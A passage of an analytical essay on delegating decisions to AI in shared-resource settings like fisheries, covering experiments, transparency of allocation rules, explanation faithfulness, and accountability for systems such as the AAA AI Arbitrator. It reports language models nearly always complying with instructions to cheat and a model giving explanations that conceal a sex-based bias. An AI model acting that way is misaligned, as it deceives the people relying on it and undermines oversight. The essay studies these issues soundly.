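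In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a machine. They said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no clear sign that they asked machines for more cheating than they asked of humans. The language models nearly always complied when told to cheat, but about half of the human agents refused to cheat fully, even though they would have earned more by complying.

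The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may refuse more often. Warnings reduced the cheating but usually did not end it. The most effective warning was a strongly worded ban on this specific kind of cheating, placed in the user's message. To rely on such bans, a fishery's managers would have to anticipate every kind of cheating and get the bans into every skipper's instructions to the AI.

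People may also be less honest towards a machine than towards a person. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) cites research by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine. If fishing crews reported their landings to software instead of a warden, the community might need more inspections on the quay.

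### Deciding before the game starts

Fernández Domingos and colleagues found a more hopeful effect in the collective-risk game that Huynh and colleagues later gave to language models. Six players started with 40 units each and had ten rounds to bring a common fund to 120. If they fell short, they faced a 90 per cent risk of losing the money they had kept.

| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
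|---|---|
| People | 8 of 12 |
| Delegates that people chose from five designs | 13 of 15 |
| Delegates that people programmed | 7 of 8 |
| People and delegates together | 11 of 16 |

Once the game began, nobody could change their delegate. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that this held people to their plans. Someone playing directly who means to contribute may stop after seeing another player pay nothing, or may be tempted to save a little in the last round, while a delegate keeps following the plan.

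Many of the delegates that people programmed also paid more when the rest of the group had paid too little. Suppose four delegates always pay 2, one always pays 0, and the sixth pays 4 whenever the others paid less than 10 between them in the previous round. If the sixth also starts with 4, the group pays 12 a round and just reaches 120 after ten rounds. The owners of the four steady contributors keep 20 each, the free rider's owner keeps 40, and the sixth delegate's owner keeps nothing. Actual payoffs varied more among people who used delegates than among people who played for themselves.

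There were too few groups to be confident that delegation helped. Across both kinds of delegate, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 groups of people. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five. The mixed groups did no better than groups of people alone, even though their delegates came from groups that had already succeeded.

The benefit may not require a machine. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe experiments by de Melo and colleagues in which people acted more fairly when they programmed an agent than when they played directly. People who wrote down in advance what they would do in every situation were as fair as those who programmed an agent. Crews might therefore gain as much from signing a fishing plan before the season as from buying delegates, provided nobody could change the plan once the season began.

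### Why delegation helped in one game and harmed in another

Cheating in the die game was safe and cost the other players nothing, whereas a selfish delegate in the collective-risk game put its owner's savings at risk. Some of the apparent goodwill in the second game may therefore have been self-protection.

The instructions also differed. People in the collective-risk game chose or programmed a definite pattern of payments, such as always paying 4, and could not set a dial to "profit" and leave the rest to the delegate. Specifying payments this way resembles writing a rule for each number on the die, which led to the least cheating of the three ways of instructing a machine.

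Committing in advance could also help in the collective-risk game but not in the die-rolling task, where each person acts alone and has nobody to react to. In the collective-risk game, one player's low contribution can provoke others to stop contributing, but a delegate whose choices are already fixed doesn't react this way.

To find out which difference matters, researchers could run the collective-risk game with some people setting a payment for each situation and others turning a dial between the group's interest and their own. Half the people in each condition could change their instructions between rounds. If vague instructions are the main danger, the dial should lower contributions whether or not people can change it. Until someone runs this test, a fishery that allows delegates would be wise to require definite instructions, such as a maximum catch for each week, and to fix them before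 the season opens.

### Advisers, coaches and delegates

People may not want to hand over a decision even when doing so would benefit them. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip was worth different amounts to different players, so a good trade left both sides better off. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. As an adviser, the model suggested a move. As a coach, it commented on the player's own plan, and as a delegate, it moved for the player without asking. Players could always ignore the help, and they could not see whether others were using it.

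When asked which AI they would want next time, 44 per cent of participants chose the adviser, 19 per cent the delegate and 15 per cent the coach. The rest wanted none of them. Yet groups did best with delegates. Groups without AI captured about 54 per cent of the possible gains from trade. Access to delegates added 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser.

Zhu and colleagues call the improvement with delegates significant in their summary, but it was not significant once they corrected for testing three kinds of help (p = .10). They also took the groups without AI from an earlier experiment, so they did not randomly assign people to play with or without AI.

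They blame a "human filter" for the weak results of the adviser and the coach. People changed 29 per cent of the proposals they requested from the adviser, usually to make the trade smaller. After hearing from the coach, only 30.5 per cent changed their offers, and people almost never changed their decisions about whether to accept someone else's offer. Waiting for the model also took about ten of the 60 seconds players had for each turn, which made it harder to think about the advice.

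The filter can't fully explain the difference, because completed trades that began with the adviser were about as numerous and as valuable as those that began with the delegate. The difference came from the trades people proposed without help, which were worth more in the delegate games. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegates' bolder offers improved everyone's trading. Players who never let the delegate make an offer earned 21.6 per cent more than people in the earlier experiment, but this was not significant after correction either (p = .16). These players had also chosen to play without help, so they may have been better traders already.

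Because nobody could see who was using AI, these players did not face the penalty of about 18 per cent that Godazgar and colleagues found for carrying the AI label. The average gain per person with delegates was about 16 per cent. The games are too different to subtract one figure from the other, but the penalty for visibly using a delegate could plausibly cancel out the gain from its trading.

People's caution can also be reasonable, since small, even swaps can show goodwill to someone they will deal with again. That reason did not apply to strangers in a single session. As a compromise, Zhu and colleagues propose that the delegate's move go ahead after a short delay unless its owner stops it. They have not tested this, and it would save little effort for owners who feel they must check every move.

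### Representatives that speak for people

*Habermolt* describes a public website that extends delegation from trades to political opinions. An AI representative interviews its user and keeps notes on the answers. It periodically looks through the open debates, joins those where it judges it knows the user well enough, and writes an opinion from its notes. It can do this without the user knowing that the debate is taking place. The representative can also propose a statement for the whole group, and it ranks the statements others propose. The site picks the winning statement with the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does.

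By May 2026, 159 representatives had written 2,404 opinions in 140 debates. The opinions they wrote from their notes were more alike than those they wrote after interviewing the user about the topic, with average similarities of 0.745 and 0.649 on a scale where 1 means identical. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive.

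This suggests that the language model filled gaps with the views it usually produces. But the comparison uses only 33 opinions from interviews, and people who complete an interview may already hold more unusual views. If the pattern holds, a debate with hundreds of representatives could look like broad participation while mostly repeating what one model tends to write.

Users can correct, rewrite or withdraw anything their representative has said, and a weekly email points them to the action most likely to be wrong. Of 91 users whose representatives ran on the site, only eight had revised an opinion. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked, so the low number is not evidence that the representatives did well.

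When a user corrects a mistake, the correction usually changes the representative's notes and therefore its future opinions, but even then the opinions it has already given in other debates stay as they were. The more debates it has joined, the more opinions there are to repair.

An obvious remedy is to require an interview on the topic before a representative takes part in any binding decision. A crew, for example, would have to talk about the closed season before its representative could speak on it. These interviews would take up some of the time the representative was supposed to save, and a community could make only as many binding decisions as its members can think about.

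## What transparency has to show

People who leave decisions to a machine because they can't attend to all of them still need a way to check the results. Transparency can mean telling them that a machine is involved, what goal it pursues, what rule it follows, or why it made a particular decision. An operator can disclose one of these and withhold the rest. For example, telling a crew that software sets the quotas doesn't explain why its own quota fell by a third.

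Knowing that a machine is involved mainly changes how people treat whoever it acts for. Knowing the system's goal is more informative, but two systems with the same goal can treat the same person very differently. If people know the rule it follows, they can predict what will happen to them, and if the rule is simple enough, they can work out the reason for any decision themselves.

### A rule short enough to explain

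The trained planner in the pool game shared more equally as the pool filled. Koster and colleagues imitated this with their earlier formula, which mixes equal and proportional shares. This time the weight on the equal share depended on the size of the pool, *R*:

*w* = (*R* ÷ 200)²²

They tried about 100 exponents on simulated players and kept 22, which earned those players the most. With an exponent that high, the weight stays close to zero until the pool is nearly full.

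Suppose one player returned nothing in the last round, one made half of all the returns, and the other two made a quarter each. With 180 flowers in the pool, the weight is about 0.10. The equal part gives each player about 4.5 flowers. The player who made half of the returns also gets half of the remaining 162, for a total of about 86.

| Flowers in the pool | Weight on equal shares | Player who returned nothing | Players who made a quarter of the returns | Player who made half of the returns |
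|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00 | 0 | 25 | 50 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4 | 45 | 86 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15 | 47.5 | 80 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When the pool holds fewer than about 169 flowers, a player who returned nothing receives less than one flower. Players can return only whole flowers, so this player has to sit out until the others rebuild the pool. The rule therefore excludes the player temporarily and gives them a way back, although neither effect is written into it.

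The players read that the manager would tend to give flowers to everyone when there were "a lot" in the field, and would favour those who had returned the most when there were few. They did not see the formula, so someone who thought 150 out of 200 was a lot would have been badly misled.

### Two tests against the trained planner

In Experiment 2, Koster and colleagues assigned 40 groups of four to each of three managers: the proportional rule, the new rule and the trained planner. Groups under the new rule and the planner earned more than those under the proportional rule, and their earnings did not differ significantly from each other. The new rule divided the earnings more equally than either of the others.

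For Experiment 3, the researchers retrained the planner on more human games, including some played under the new rule, and doubled the number of groups to 80 per manager. This time the planner's groups earned significantly more, though the researchers describe the difference as slight. The new rule again produced more equal earnings. In this game, replacing the neural network with a rule people could understand lowered earnings only slightly.

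A more varied commons may need a rule that is harder to explain to a fishing crew, such as the one Oin and colleagues based partly on how well connected each pool was.

After each experiment, players rated their manager on a five-point scale. The new rule scored higher than the planner on fairness, ease of understanding, encouraging contributions, and players' willingness to play under it again. But each player rated only the manager they had just played under, so nobody chose between the two.

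### What the players may have liked

The comparison has a serious flaw because players under the new rule read how it divided the pool, while the planner's players read only that it aimed to let everyone make as much money as possible. Koster and colleagues deliberately made the planner's message less informative. The players may therefore have liked the explanation, the more equal earnings, or the rule itself. The 2024 version shows that the planner also excluded generous players more often than the new rule did, which could easily seem unfair. Higher earnings can't explain the ratings, because groups under the new rule earned no more than the planner's groups.

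Other research suggests that an explanation can improve ratings by itself. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* reports that explanations made people feel more fairly informed, which in turn made the whole process seem fairer. *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021) describes an experiment by Kizilcec on an algorithm that graded work, in which explaining the procedure tended to raise trust but adding the details of the calculation lowered it. The same paper cites older research in which even empty explanations influenced people, but only when the stakes were low, as they were in the pool game, where players had only a few pounds at stake.

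Transparency may lower trust because the details disclosed reveal a real fault, so a fall in trust is not necessarily a failure. Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, want algorithms that people perceive as fair and adopt. A community should also want explanations that help it notice when an algorithm is unfair.

### The missing control

To find out what the players liked, researchers could vary the message and the manager separately:

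| Manager | What players read |
|---|---|
| New rule | How it divides the pool |
| New rule | Only its goal |
| Trained planner | How it tends to divide the pool |
| Trained planner | Only its goal |
| Planner retrained to match the new rule's equality | Only its goal |

The second condition would not require deception, because the researchers chose the new rule's exponent to maximise simulated players' earnings, which is the same goal they described to the planner's players. For the last condition, they could use the reward for equality they have already tried in simulation.

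If the explanation matters, the new rule's ratings will fall when players read only its goal. If equality matters, the retrained planner will get better ratings than the original. If players still rate the new rule higher than the retrained planner when they read only the goal of each, that would suggest they like something else about the rule.

Koster and colleagues asked whether the manager's policy was easy to understand. The researchers should also pay players to predict their next allocation, because people can feel they understand a rule and still be wrong about what it will allocate at 150 flowers.

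### What a language-model mediator can show

The trained planner always makes the same allocation after the same history. An inspector with a copy of the planner and a full record of the game could confirm that the operator had not altered a decision, even without understanding why the planner made it. This check is harder with a language model, which usually chooses its words partly at random. Tessler and colleagues accept that such a model follows no fixed rule, which allows it to handle almost any opinion but can make its output seem less legitimate.

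An operator can still disclose the steps around the model. The operator of the Habermas Machine, for example, could publish the voting rule and the predicted ballots so that anyone could recount the simulated election. Tessler and colleagues report that this election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed, and it is also the easiest part to check. But a recount can't detect a mistaken prediction, which participants would have to correct themselves.

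A recount also wouldn't reveal that a view was missing from every draft. If none of the 16 drafts mentions the town's shellfish gatherers, no voting rule can choose one that does. The machine's designers ensured that no two drafts were identical, but not that the drafts covered the range of opinion. Publishing all 16 would show the gatherers that nobody had been able to vote for a draft that mentioned their concern.

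### From a contribution to the final text

Zaghouani proposes tracing each clause of the final statement to the contributions behind it. Participants could then ask what their contribution had changed, or why a clause was there.

The software would first look for contributions that resemble the clause. It would then remove one, generate the clause again and measure how much it changed, because the mediator might have written the same clause without that contribution. Zaghouani estimates that processing a consultation this way would cost about $8 for 500 participants and $800 for 50,000, though for the larger group staff would need more than a day to review the results.

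He imagines 200 people discussing transport, 12 of whom want vehicles that wheelchair users can board. The draft mentions only "inclusive design". When one of the 12 people objects, the system offers alternative wordings, and the objector picks one. A trace is useful here because it shows that the draft barely reflects what the 12 asked for.

Removing one contribution at a time could make a popular request look unimportant. Suppose 30 shellfish gatherers all ask for the same closed area. If the software removes one request, 29 remain and the clause probably stays the same, so none of the 30 appears to have mattered. The software would have to remove all 30 together to show their combined effect. It would also have to generate each version several times to separate the effect of removing the requests from the model's random variation.

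Zaghouani has not tested the system and leaves open whether tracing would increase or reduce trust. He also warns that it could discourage candour. A deckhand who criticises the owner of the largest fleet would not want readers of the published statement to trace the criticism back to him. One solution would be to show people the full trace of their own contributions but publish only the totals for each group.

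### Whether published rules are easier to game

When a rule is published, people can see how to exploit it. The new rule in the pool game is weakest when the pool is full, because everyone then gets 50 flowers regardless of what they returned. Suppose one player never returns anything, while the other three return 80 per cent of what they receive, more than the 71 per cent needed to sustain a pool. After the first round, the pool holds 168 flowers, then 187, then 197, and the free rider receives about 1, 11 and 37. Over a long game, the free rider averages about 20 flowers a round, while the others keep about 11 each.

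But knowing the rule also helps the other three defend themselves. If they return only 71 per cent, the pool stays at about 150 and the free rider gets almost nothing. The three each receive about 50 flowers and keep 14.3, as much as they would if all four cooperated. If they didn't know the rule, they might keep rebuilding the pool to the free rider's benefit.

Secrecy would not prevent this kind of exploitation for long. Koster and colleagues worked out the main features of the planner's policy by studying its allocations, and a large fleet could pay an analyst to do the same. A small crew probably couldn't, so a secret rule may favour those who can afford to decipher it.

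A rule is safer to publish when people can't easily fake the information it uses. In the pool game, a computer recorded every return, so the only way to earn a larger proportional share was to return more, which is what the rule is meant to encourage. But a quota based on crews' own catch reports would reward lying. Fishery managers could publish the quota rule but keep secret which landings inspectors will weigh.

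People in a mediated discussion can also exaggerate, and Tessler and colleagues warn that comparing the strength of people's preferences may encourage this. Suppose three crews score two statements out of 10. Two crews give the first statement 6 and the second 5, and the third crew gives them 5 and 6. The first statement wins by 17 points to 16. If the third crew exaggerates and gives them 0 and 10, the second wins by 20 points to 12. If only the order of preference counts, the first wins by two votes to one in both cases. With more than two statements, people can sometimes gain by misreporting their order, but exaggerating the strength of their preferences has no effect on the result.

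If each clause is traced to the contributions behind it, people could also submit paraphrases of popular ideas to claim influence over the result. Zaghouani suggests testing for this by adding near-copies of contributions and checking that the three main sources listed for each clause rarely change.

### Asking the model for its reasons

When asked to explain a decision, a language model may give a convincing answer that doesn't describe how it reached that decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. It adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision, so a mediator that has to justify its drafts might write different ones.

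Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps others predict its next. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers scored the improvement as

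(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, the score is 0.3, because it removed 30 per cent of the errors. Across 18 models, scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model has access to some information about its own decision-making that outsiders lack.

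However, about 7 per cent of explanations from the leading models, and up to 15 per cent from the smallest, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It went straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. Its first explanation gave no hint that the sex of the victims mattered.

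Mayne and colleagues found that most misleading explanations involved ordinary features of the task, such as a person's education when the model was predicting income. They think models mainly have trouble putting their reasoning into words, although the example above looks like concealed bias. Larger commercial models did not consistently explain themselves better than smaller ones, so using more capable models as mediators may not solve the problem.

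These tests involved choosing between two answers. A mediator that condenses hundreds of opinions has many more decisions to explain. Even if its explanations are usually helpful, they may mislead a crew about the one decision the crew wants to challenge.

A crew can treat an AI mediator's explanation as a claim to test. Suppose the mediator leaves the crew's proposal out of a draft, with the explanation that another crew had already made the same point. An auditor can remove the other crew's contribution and rerun the mediator several times. If the proposal still never appears, the explanation was probably wrong, and the crew has good reason to demand another draft.

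## Who answers for a machine's decision

A crew that demands another draft needs someone who is obliged to provide it. When an AI planner manages a commons, an identifiable person or body must have set its goal, and someone outside the operating company must be able to suspend the planner. A crew must also be able to appeal to a person who can change its quota, and whoever caused a bad decision must bear part of the resulting loss. Crews need these safeguards whether or not a machine can itself be responsible.

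Suspending a planner mid-season would leave the crews without quotas, so they have to agree beforehand on a fallback, such as last year's quotas cut by a tenth. Otherwise, stopping a faulty planner might do more damage than letting it run, and the operator could use that as a reason never to stop it.

Appeals are difficult for a similar reason, because any fish awarded to one crew must come from the others or from the stock. If the planner distributes 980 tonnes of a safe catch of 1,000 and keeps 20 in reserve, a crew that wins its appeal can receive fish from the reserve without reducing another crew's share. The decision must also come quickly, because a crew that wins in the tenth week of a 20-week season has already lost half the season.

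### A change of goal that nobody notices

The operator decides what the planner tries to achieve, and a small change to that goal can be hard to detect. Suppose ten crews share 1,000 tonnes, and the planner picks the quotas *x* that maximise

*w*₁ log *x*₁ + *w*₂ log *x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀ log *x*₁₀

where each *w* is the weight the operator puts on one crew's interests. Under this formula, a crew's share of the catch equals its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If every weight is 1, each crew gets 100 tonnes.

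Now the operator raises the largest fleet's weight to 1.2. That fleet's quota rises to about 118 tonnes, and the other nine get about 98 each. If their quotas normally change by ten tonnes a year with the state of the fish stock, none of the nine is likely to notice a loss of two tonnes.

An inspector could find the change by running last year's data through this year's planner. Both runs use the same data, so a drop from 100 tonnes to 98 must come from the planner. The operator may have good reasons for updating its software, but it would have to explain the difference. The test works only if the operator gives an independent party a copy of every version before the season opens.

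### Users who check and developers who cut corners

An operator's conduct depends partly on what it could lose. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this with a population of users and a population of AI developers who meet repeatedly. A developer supplies either safe AI, which costs extra to make, or unsafe AI, which may bring a penalty.

Users can always use the AI, never use it, or check it every round and stop using it once it proves unsafe. In two other strategies, users also start by checking every round. In one, they check less often after several safe rounds in a row, like the trusting player in Perret and colleagues' model. In the other, they stop trusting a developer after several unsafe rounds and then check only occasionally whether it has improved. People copy those who are doing better, so strategies that earn more become more common.

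The researchers' main example lasts ten rounds. Safe AI is worth 4 a round to the user, and the developer also earns 4 for each round of use. Safety costs the developer 0.5 a round, and unsafe AI costs the user 0.8. Users change their habits after three rounds and then check a quarter of the time. Suppose also that a check costs 0.4, and that the penalty is only 0.1 for each round in which someone uses an unsafe system. The average payoffs per round are then:

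| User's strategy | User, safe AI | User, unsafe AI | Developer, safe AI | Developer, unsafe AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use, never check | 4.00 | −0.80 | 3.50 | 3.90 |
| Never use | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Check every round | 3.60 | −0.48 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Check less after three safe rounds | 3.81 | −0.48 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Check less after three unsafe rounds | 3.60 | −0.27 | 3.50 | 0.39 |

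A user who checks less often after three safe rounds makes 4.75 checks on average, which reduce the user's payoff by 1.9 over the game, or 0.19 a round. A developer earns more from unsafe AI than from safe AI when users never check (3.90 compared with 3.50), but loses nearly everything when users do check, because they leave after one round.

For very large populations, Bashir and colleagues found three simple long-run outcomes:

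- Nobody uses AI, and developers make it unsafe. This is stable whenever unsafe AI does users more harm than good.
- Everybody uses unsafe AI. This is stable if unsafe AI still benefits users on balance and the penalty is smaller than the extra cost of safety.
- Everybody uses safe AI. This is stable if the penalty is larger than the extra cost of safety.

In the example, the penalty would have to rise from 0.1 to more than 0.5 to make safe, widely used AI stable. But a community that starts out distrustful can stay that way no matter how heavy the penalty is, because when nobody uses AI, a developer loses 0.5 a round by making it safe and nothing by making it unsafe.

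Bashir and colleagues add the condition that the cost of checking must be low enough for users to check at least occasionally. Safe and widely used AI can be stable without this condition, because a large enough penalty deters developers even if no user ever checks. Checking matters most when penalties are too weak to deter developers on their own. In simulations with a penalty of 0.1, developers became safe when the cost of checking was low. At a cost of 0.5, they alternated between safe and unsafe, and at a cost of 1, they became unsafe and users stopped using AI.

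The thresholds depend on how people learn. When the simulated users and developers learned from their own experience instead of copying others, safe AI mostly persisted at a checking cost of 1 but disappeared at 2. When they learned faster and experimented less, it disappeared at 1. Regulators can conclude that cheaper checks help, but they can't tell from these simulations how cheap the checks need to be.

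### Twelve checkers in a hundred

The table also shows that safe AI can earn developers more even if only a small share of users check. If a share *k* of users check and the rest never do, an unsafe developer earns 3.9(1 − *k*) + 0.39*k* on average. This is less than the 3.5 it would earn from safe AI once *k* exceeds about 11 per cent. Above that share, the users who check also protect those who don't.

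However, each of the twelve gives up at least 0.19 a round that the others keep. A self-interested user would start checking only if they thought the chance of the developer being unsafe was above 37 per cent. Checking is therefore a social dilemma too. The crews could escape it by sharing the cost of one inspector, much as Nepalese farmers appoint monitors for their canals. Bashir and colleagues recommend accessible audits, standard documentation and independent evaluations, which would make checking cheaper for everyone.

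### What the model leaves out

In the model, checking works because users who find a fault can leave, which crews under a binding planner cannot do. If the model's users had to stay, an unsafe operator would keep earning 3.9 a round however many of them checked, and only the penalty could make safety worthwhile. A binding planner therefore needs heavier penalties than a voluntary one. A power to suspend the planner could provide some of the same deterrence, provided the operator earns nothing while it is off.

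The model also applies the penalty every time someone uses an unsafe system, even if nobody checks. But real penalties depend on somebody finding the fault. If inspectors catch one breach in 20, the fine has to exceed 10 to deter an operator who saves 0.5 per breach.

Each developer is also either safe or unsafe for the whole game, so none can build up a good record and then quietly change the goal, which is the danger with the reweighted quotas. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they left out regulators who make their own choices, differences in users' ability to check, and incidents that only some people see. They chose the payoffs for illustration, so the 11 per cent figure applies to their example and not to any real market.

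### The AI Arbitrator

Some people already let an AI system draft a decision that will bind them. In arbitration, the parties to a dispute agree to accept a private person's ruling instead of going to court. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers such cases, launched its "AI Arbitrator" in November 2025 for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. According to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the AAA trained it on more than 1,500 past awards, and in May 2026 it handled claims of up to $25,000. It has since also begun to take commercial cases.

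Both sides must opt in to using the American Arbitration Association's (AAA's) AI arbitrator. They submit their arguments and evidence, the system summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries. A human arbitrator edits the system's list of key issues and comments on its analysis. The system then drafts an award, which the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite before signing. The AAA's *AI Arbitrator* page advertises savings of 35 to 45 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time, but these are the AAA's own figures.

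The strongest part of this arrangement is that the parties consent to it. Few users of a commons would be as free to decline. The route of appeal is much weaker. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a party has ten business days to ask the arbitrator to correct clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but the arbitrator may not reconsider the decision itself.

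The people responsible for a mistake also risk little beyond their reputation and future work. In *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association (AAA) assures parties that accountability "stays human". But parties who accept the rules also agree that neither the AAA nor the arbitrator is liable for any act or omission, and that neither will have to testify about the case in court. Arbitrators have long had such protection, for the good reason that the losing side would otherwise be tempted to sue them.

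The rules also let the AAA change the system. The version of the rules in force when a case is filed governs that case throughout, but no similar guarantee covers the software, which the AAA updates from time to time. The AAA publishes release notes, but two parties with similar disputes six months apart could still get drafts from different versions, and neither could find out whether that had affected the result.

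### When review is more than a signature

The AAA tells the public that the AI Arbitrator does not decide cases, but under the rules the parties consent to let it "make a preliminary decision" for a human to review. The better description depends on what the reviewer does.

A Canadian case shows what can happen when a person signs a decision without checking it. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes a claim for 1,225,000 Canadian dollars that care providers in Québec brought against a public health authority. The AAA was not involved. The arbitrator dismissed the claim in August 2025 because a 90-day deadline had passed. Every legal source he had cited turned out to be fictitious. He said he had written the award himself, asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, and not checked them.

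In April 2026 the Quebec Superior Court annulled the award because the arbitrator had handed part of his job to AI. An error of law would not have been enough, so the same wrong answer might have stood if he had reached it unaided. The court accepted that an arbitrator may use AI for research, as judges use law clerks, but held that the reasoning must remain the arbitrator's own. It added that a reasoned award may stand despite minor use of AI, but that this one could not because the invented sources were its only legal authority. The parties had to appoint a new arbitrator and begin again.

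The court could find this failure because anyone can look up a citation. But if an AI system gives too little weight to a builder's invoices and the arbitrator doesn't notice, the award may look sound. Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) summarises the AAA's guidance of March 2025, which requires arbitrators to check AI output against primary sources and to keep complete control of the decision. To do both, an arbitrator needs to read the invoices, because the system's summary alone isn't enough to correct its judgement of them.

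The deadline for the award may influence which of these happens. The award is due within five business days of the last day for the parties to comment on the summaries. That may be enough time for a small claim with a few dozen pages of documents, but a larger commercial dispute could involve thousands of pages.

The AI Arbitrator also selects the human who will review its draft, from the AAA's national list. A party can have the reviewer removed for bias or for lack of independence or diligence. There is no evidence that the system favours lenient reviewers, but a random draw among qualified arbitrators would rule out that possibility.

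The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would like to know whether the human arbitrator confirmed or overturned the AI system's decision. The rate at which arbitrators overturn these decisions would be useful but hard to interpret. A rate of 2 per cent could mean that the AI system's decisions are excellent or that the arbitrators are inattentive.

To tell these apart, the AAA could have one group of arbitrators decide 100 closed cases from the documents alone, and a second group decide the same cases with the system's draft as well. If the second group agreed with the draft in 95 cases and the first reached the same result in only 80, the draft would have changed the outcome in about 15. Senior arbitrators could then examine whether those changes were improvements. The AAA could also plant errors in some of the drafts and count how many the reviewers catch.

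The parties cannot compare the system's draft with the final decision themselves, because they never see the draft or the system's analysis of the key issues. Releasing the draft would show them what the human had changed, but any difference would give the losing side grounds for complaint. Publishing the total number of drafts that humans changed across all cases would avoid that problem.

### Changing the rule in public

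The public consultations over the American rule for donor kidneys show a better way to settle a system's goal. Tessler and colleagues explain that the old rule considered how long patients had waited and how many extra years of life they could expect. Because people knew these criteria, some could ask whether the rule took account of medical urgency, and others whether it treated demographic groups fairly. A crew that doesn't know its planner's goal can complain that its quota is too small, but it can't say what the goal leaves out.

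Tessler and colleagues rely on an account by the scholar David Robinson, and their evidence that the new rule worked is mostly the praise it received. Consultation also took far too long to help when a planner fails mid-season. The power to suspend a system therefore has to be separate from the power to change its goal, so that people can suspend it within a day and take as long as they need to debate the goal.

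### Appeals that changed nothing

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments. Benefits depended on what people earned in each fortnight, but the software often had only a yearly total from the tax office, which it spread evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits. The software would assign her 1,000 dollars of income in every fortnight, including those when she had no work, and calculate that she owed money. She would then have to find old payslips to prove otherwise.

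The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". People could appeal, and some won. By 2017, tribunal members had ruled that averaging a person's income did not by itself prove a debt. The department did not challenge those rulings in a higher court, but it kept averaging other people's incomes, so an appeal could help one person without correcting the fault for everyone else. When the government eventually refunded the money, taxpayers paid for it.

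In the Netherlands, the tax authority made thousands of parents repay their entire childcare benefit, often because of small errors or missing paperwork. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that a system for selecting risky applications had unlawfully used applicants' nationality. But software was only part of the problem, because officials demanded the repayments and the courts accepted their all-or-nothing reading of the law for years. A Dutch parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that fundamental principles of the rule of law had been violated, and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government.

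The parents had human officials and human judges, so a person at each stage is not enough unless that person is willing to question the rule itself. The Australian case suggests a further safeguard for the fishery. If a crew wins an appeal for a reason that could apply to others, the operator should have to recheck every quota it set the same way, without waiting for other crews to complain.

### What the law requires

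When software alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, European Union data protection law generally lets that person contest it and demand human review. The EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so having a person sign off at the end does not necessarily remove these rights.

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight and automatic records for systems it classes as high-risk, and often an explanation for the people affected, but these duties do not yet apply. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that decide on public benefits and some that help settle disputes out of court, but it does not name fishing quotas. France already goes further on arbitration by allowing only natural persons to serve as arbitrators, according to Mayer Brown.

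The United States has no general federal right to appeal an automated decision. The Constitution requires public bodies that take away people's benefits or property to give them notice and a hearing. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to monitor AI systems that have serious effects on people and to offer human review where appropriate. In arbitration, federal law lets courts overturn awards on narrow grounds, such as corruption or bias, but not because the arbitrator misjudged the facts.

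American courts have been stricter with lawyers who rely on AI without checking it. Mayer Brown describes a Kansas case in which the court sanctioned all five lawyers responsible for two briefs containing AI-generated errors, with penalties that varied by role. A California court sanctioned a supervising partner who had never read the brief his associate prepared. A fishery could similarly divide responsibility among the people who set the planner's goal, maintain the planner and review its quotas, so that none of them could shift the blame to the others.

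In the United States, a company does not take on such a duty merely by dividing the catch for a private fishing association. The crews would depend mostly on their contract with the company. If that contract had a clause like the AAA's, which frees the operator from liability for any act or omission, a crew that lost its season to a faulty quota would probably have nobody to claim against.
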